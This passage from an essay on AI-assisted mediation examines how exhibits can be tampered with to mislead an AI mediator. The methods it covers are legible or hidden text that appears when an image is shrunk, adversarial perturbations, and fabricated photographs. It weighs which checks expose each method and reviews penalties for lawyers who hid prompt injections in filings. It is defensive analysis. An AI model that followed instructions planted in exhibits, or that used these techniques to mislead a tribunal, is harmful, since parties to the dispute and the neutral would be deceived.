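The human neutral could also examine the important photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested how well people and models recognise fabricated photographs. The study shows how much people miss when they look for tampering, although fabrication is a different problem from prompt injection. A fabricated photograph misleads even a mediator that describes it accurately, because the scene never existed, and the file need not contain an instruction. A party can also add an instruction to a genuine photograph.

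The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the kind people use in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, defective products and receipts. GPT-4o described each one, and six image generators produced synthetic versions from the descriptions. The researchers recruited 136 participants without requiring forensic training, and each participant judged ten real and ten synthetic images. Four models (GPT-5.1, two versions of Gemini 3 and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 1,400 images.

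| Images | Correct answers, people | Correct answers, average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 64.2% | 100% |
| All synthetic images | 65.4% | 44.1% |
| Made by Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Made by Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

The participants did no better than chance on images from the two most convincing generators. They also rejected more than a third of the real photographs, including just over half of the real receipts. Telling a neutral to be suspicious may therefore lead them to reject genuine evidence. Slower answers were less accurate, with 61% correct in the slowest fifth and 72% in the fastest, probably because participants spent longer on difficult images. They couldn't enlarge the images, so a trained examiner with the original file might do better.

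The models never called a real photograph synthetic, so in this test a verdict of "synthetic" was always right, but a verdict of "real" was much less reliable. If half the photographs in a file are real and half come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, then at the models' average detection rate, a photograph they call real has about a 52% chance of being real, compared with 50% before the check.

A small perturbation is even harder for a person to notice than a fabricated scene, because it needn't produce a strange shadow or an impossible object. But a person can still catch its effect by comparing the mediator's report with the exhibit. If the mediator reports an intact floor and the photograph plainly shows a crack, something has gone wrong. As with listening to the voicemail, this comparison works best when the exhibit is clear.

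The neutral's reading of an exhibit will be more independent if they write it down before they see the AI's. They probably can't do this for every exhibit without losing much of the time the AI saves, so someone has to choose the decisive ones. The AI shouldn't make that choice alone, since an attack could make it treat a damaging photograph as unimportant. Each party could name a few exhibits that the neutral must examine in person.

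CNJ warns in its technical guidance that, in courts with many cases, human review may become a formality unless reviewers can see the sources, the processing records and any suspicious passages.

### Which check exposes which attack

A tribunal that plans ahead can check an exhibit in four ways. It can compare the exhibit with the original from the phone or archive, give the opposing party the exact version that the model read, ask the model about several versions, or have a person examine the exhibit. The table shows what each check is likely to reveal about a photograph.

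| What someone did | Original file | Exact version the model read | Several versions | Person's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added legible words to the file | The edit | The words | Perhaps a different answer | The words |
| Hid words that appear when the image shrinks | The edit | The words | Probably a different answer | Only a clear misreading |
| Added a perturbation | The edit | Usually nothing | Perhaps a different answer | Only a clear misreading |
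| Put words in the scene before taking the photograph | Nothing | The words | Perhaps a different answer | The words |
| Fabricated the photograph | Perhaps that no original exists | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Sometimes an inconsistency |

The best way to check for a perturbation is to have a computer compare the submitted file with the original pixel by pixel. An examiner would have to allow for ordinary compression, which also changes pixels. The larger difficulty is that the owner controls the phone that holds the slab photograph and could replace the original before anyone asks for it. An early request helps, as does a copy that the owner sent to someone else before the dispute.

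The operator can also record a hash of each exhibit when a party files it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. It can later show that the operator kept the submitted file intact, but not what the owner did before filing. Tan and colleagues recommend provenance systems such as C2PA Content Credentials, which attach signed information about a file's origin and editing. If the camera signs the photograph when the owner takes it, the record can reveal a perturbation added later, but not a note taped to the column beforehand.

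The opponent should receive the exact resized image or transcript that the AI read, as well as the exhibit as filed. Words that appear only after the image is shrunk will then be visible, though faint text may still need higher contrast. The opponent should also receive the AI's description of the exhibit so they can check it against the original.

Disclosure can also help a party test tampered exhibits before filing them. The operator can reduce this risk by sharing the model's name, settings and questions only after both parties have submitted their evidence. Waiting works less well against a large contractor or insurer that appears before the same tribunal every month.

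The operator can keep the original exhibit and test it by asking the model about both the original and a cleaned copy. If light compression disables an attack, the model's answers about the original and the compressed copy will usually differ. But an attack designed to survive compression may still work, and a faint crack can disappear from a smaller copy of an untampered image. A changed answer is therefore a reason for a person to examine the exhibit, but an unchanged answer doesn't rule out an attack.

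If the operator asks several models instead, they may give the same wrong reading, because perturbations like those of Jia and colleagues can mislead many commercial models.

The equivalent checks for the voicemail are to get the message from the phone company, if it still has a copy, share the transcript, and have someone listen to the recording.

### Originals, duplicates and cleaned copies

Rule 1003 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally lets a party use a duplicate in place of the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair. Rule 1001 requires a duplicate to reproduce the original accurately. These rules usually don't bind mediators or arbitrators, but they offer a sensible test for sanitized exhibits.

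A lightly compressed photograph that still shows the crack would probably pass, but a copy in which a diffusion model had replaced the crack with smooth concrete would not, however natural it looked. Suspected tampering also raises a question about authenticity, so the parties have the strongest claim to see the original when the operator most wants to rely on a cleaned copy.

Rule 1006 covers summaries of records too bulky to examine conveniently in court, and requires the party offering the summary to make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties. The same principle would let the owner check an AI mediator's account of the builder's diary against the diary itself, although the rule wasn't written for AI descriptions.

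CNJ's guidance similarly recommends keeping suspicious text out of the model's main input but preserving it, along with the page it came from and the reason for setting it apart. A person can then restore a legitimate line that the software removed by mistake.

CNJ also looks for signs of concealment, such as white or tiny letters, hidden layers and text outside the visible page. A foreman's order in ordinary ink has none of these, so this approach is less likely to remove it than a filter that looks for commands, though an order in faint pencil might still count as low contrast. The approach would miss a false note in ordinary ink or an adversarial perturbation.

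### Penalties

The Brazilian penalties vary widely. In the Supreme Court's first case, two justices voted for a fine of R$3,242. Maia (2026) reports in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that another lawyer was fined R$5,000 the following week. A state judge in Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The Parauapebas fine was larger still, and Sagin notes that the court could have imposed up to 20% of the claim.

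A fine deters only if the tribunal is likely to catch the attempt. Ignoring other costs, tampering pays when:

**g × V > p × F**

Here *V* is the value of the claim, *g* is the increase in the party's chance of winning, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine. Suppose the fine is 10% of the claim. If the tribunal catches half of all attempts, tampering is profitable when it raises the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. If the tribunal catches only one in 50, as it might with perturbations, any increase above 0.2 percentage points is enough.

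For lawyers, the other consequences may matter more. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that a state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for using hidden commands. Parties without a law licence, such as a builder or a warehouse owner, can't be suspended in this way.

It may also be harder to decide whom to punish when the instruction is in an exhibit. The Parauapebas judge held the lawyers responsible because lawyers draft the initial claim and the client has no direct part in it. A photograph usually comes from the client, and the lawyer may not know that anyone altered it. The client may not know either, if an employee or consultant prepared the file.

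Intent can also be hard to prove. The wording of white text shows its purpose, and the Connecticut judge treated the decision to hide it as evidence of malice. He added that the plaintiff had been free to address the use of AI in visible text. On that reasoning, a caption that openly calls the crack structural is ordinary argument, and even a visible note to an AI reader might escape a penalty. A perturbation is hidden but contains no words, so the tribunal would probably need an expert to show that it changes the model's answer and didn't come from ordinary photo editing.

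Excluding the tampered exhibit can reward the party who tampered with it. Suppose the builder had to disclose the voicemail, which clearly contained a question, and added a perturbation to make the AI call the question an order. Excluding the recording would rid him of evidence that hurt his case. The tribunal could instead obtain a clean copy from the phone company or, if none survives, assume that the original would have helped the owner.
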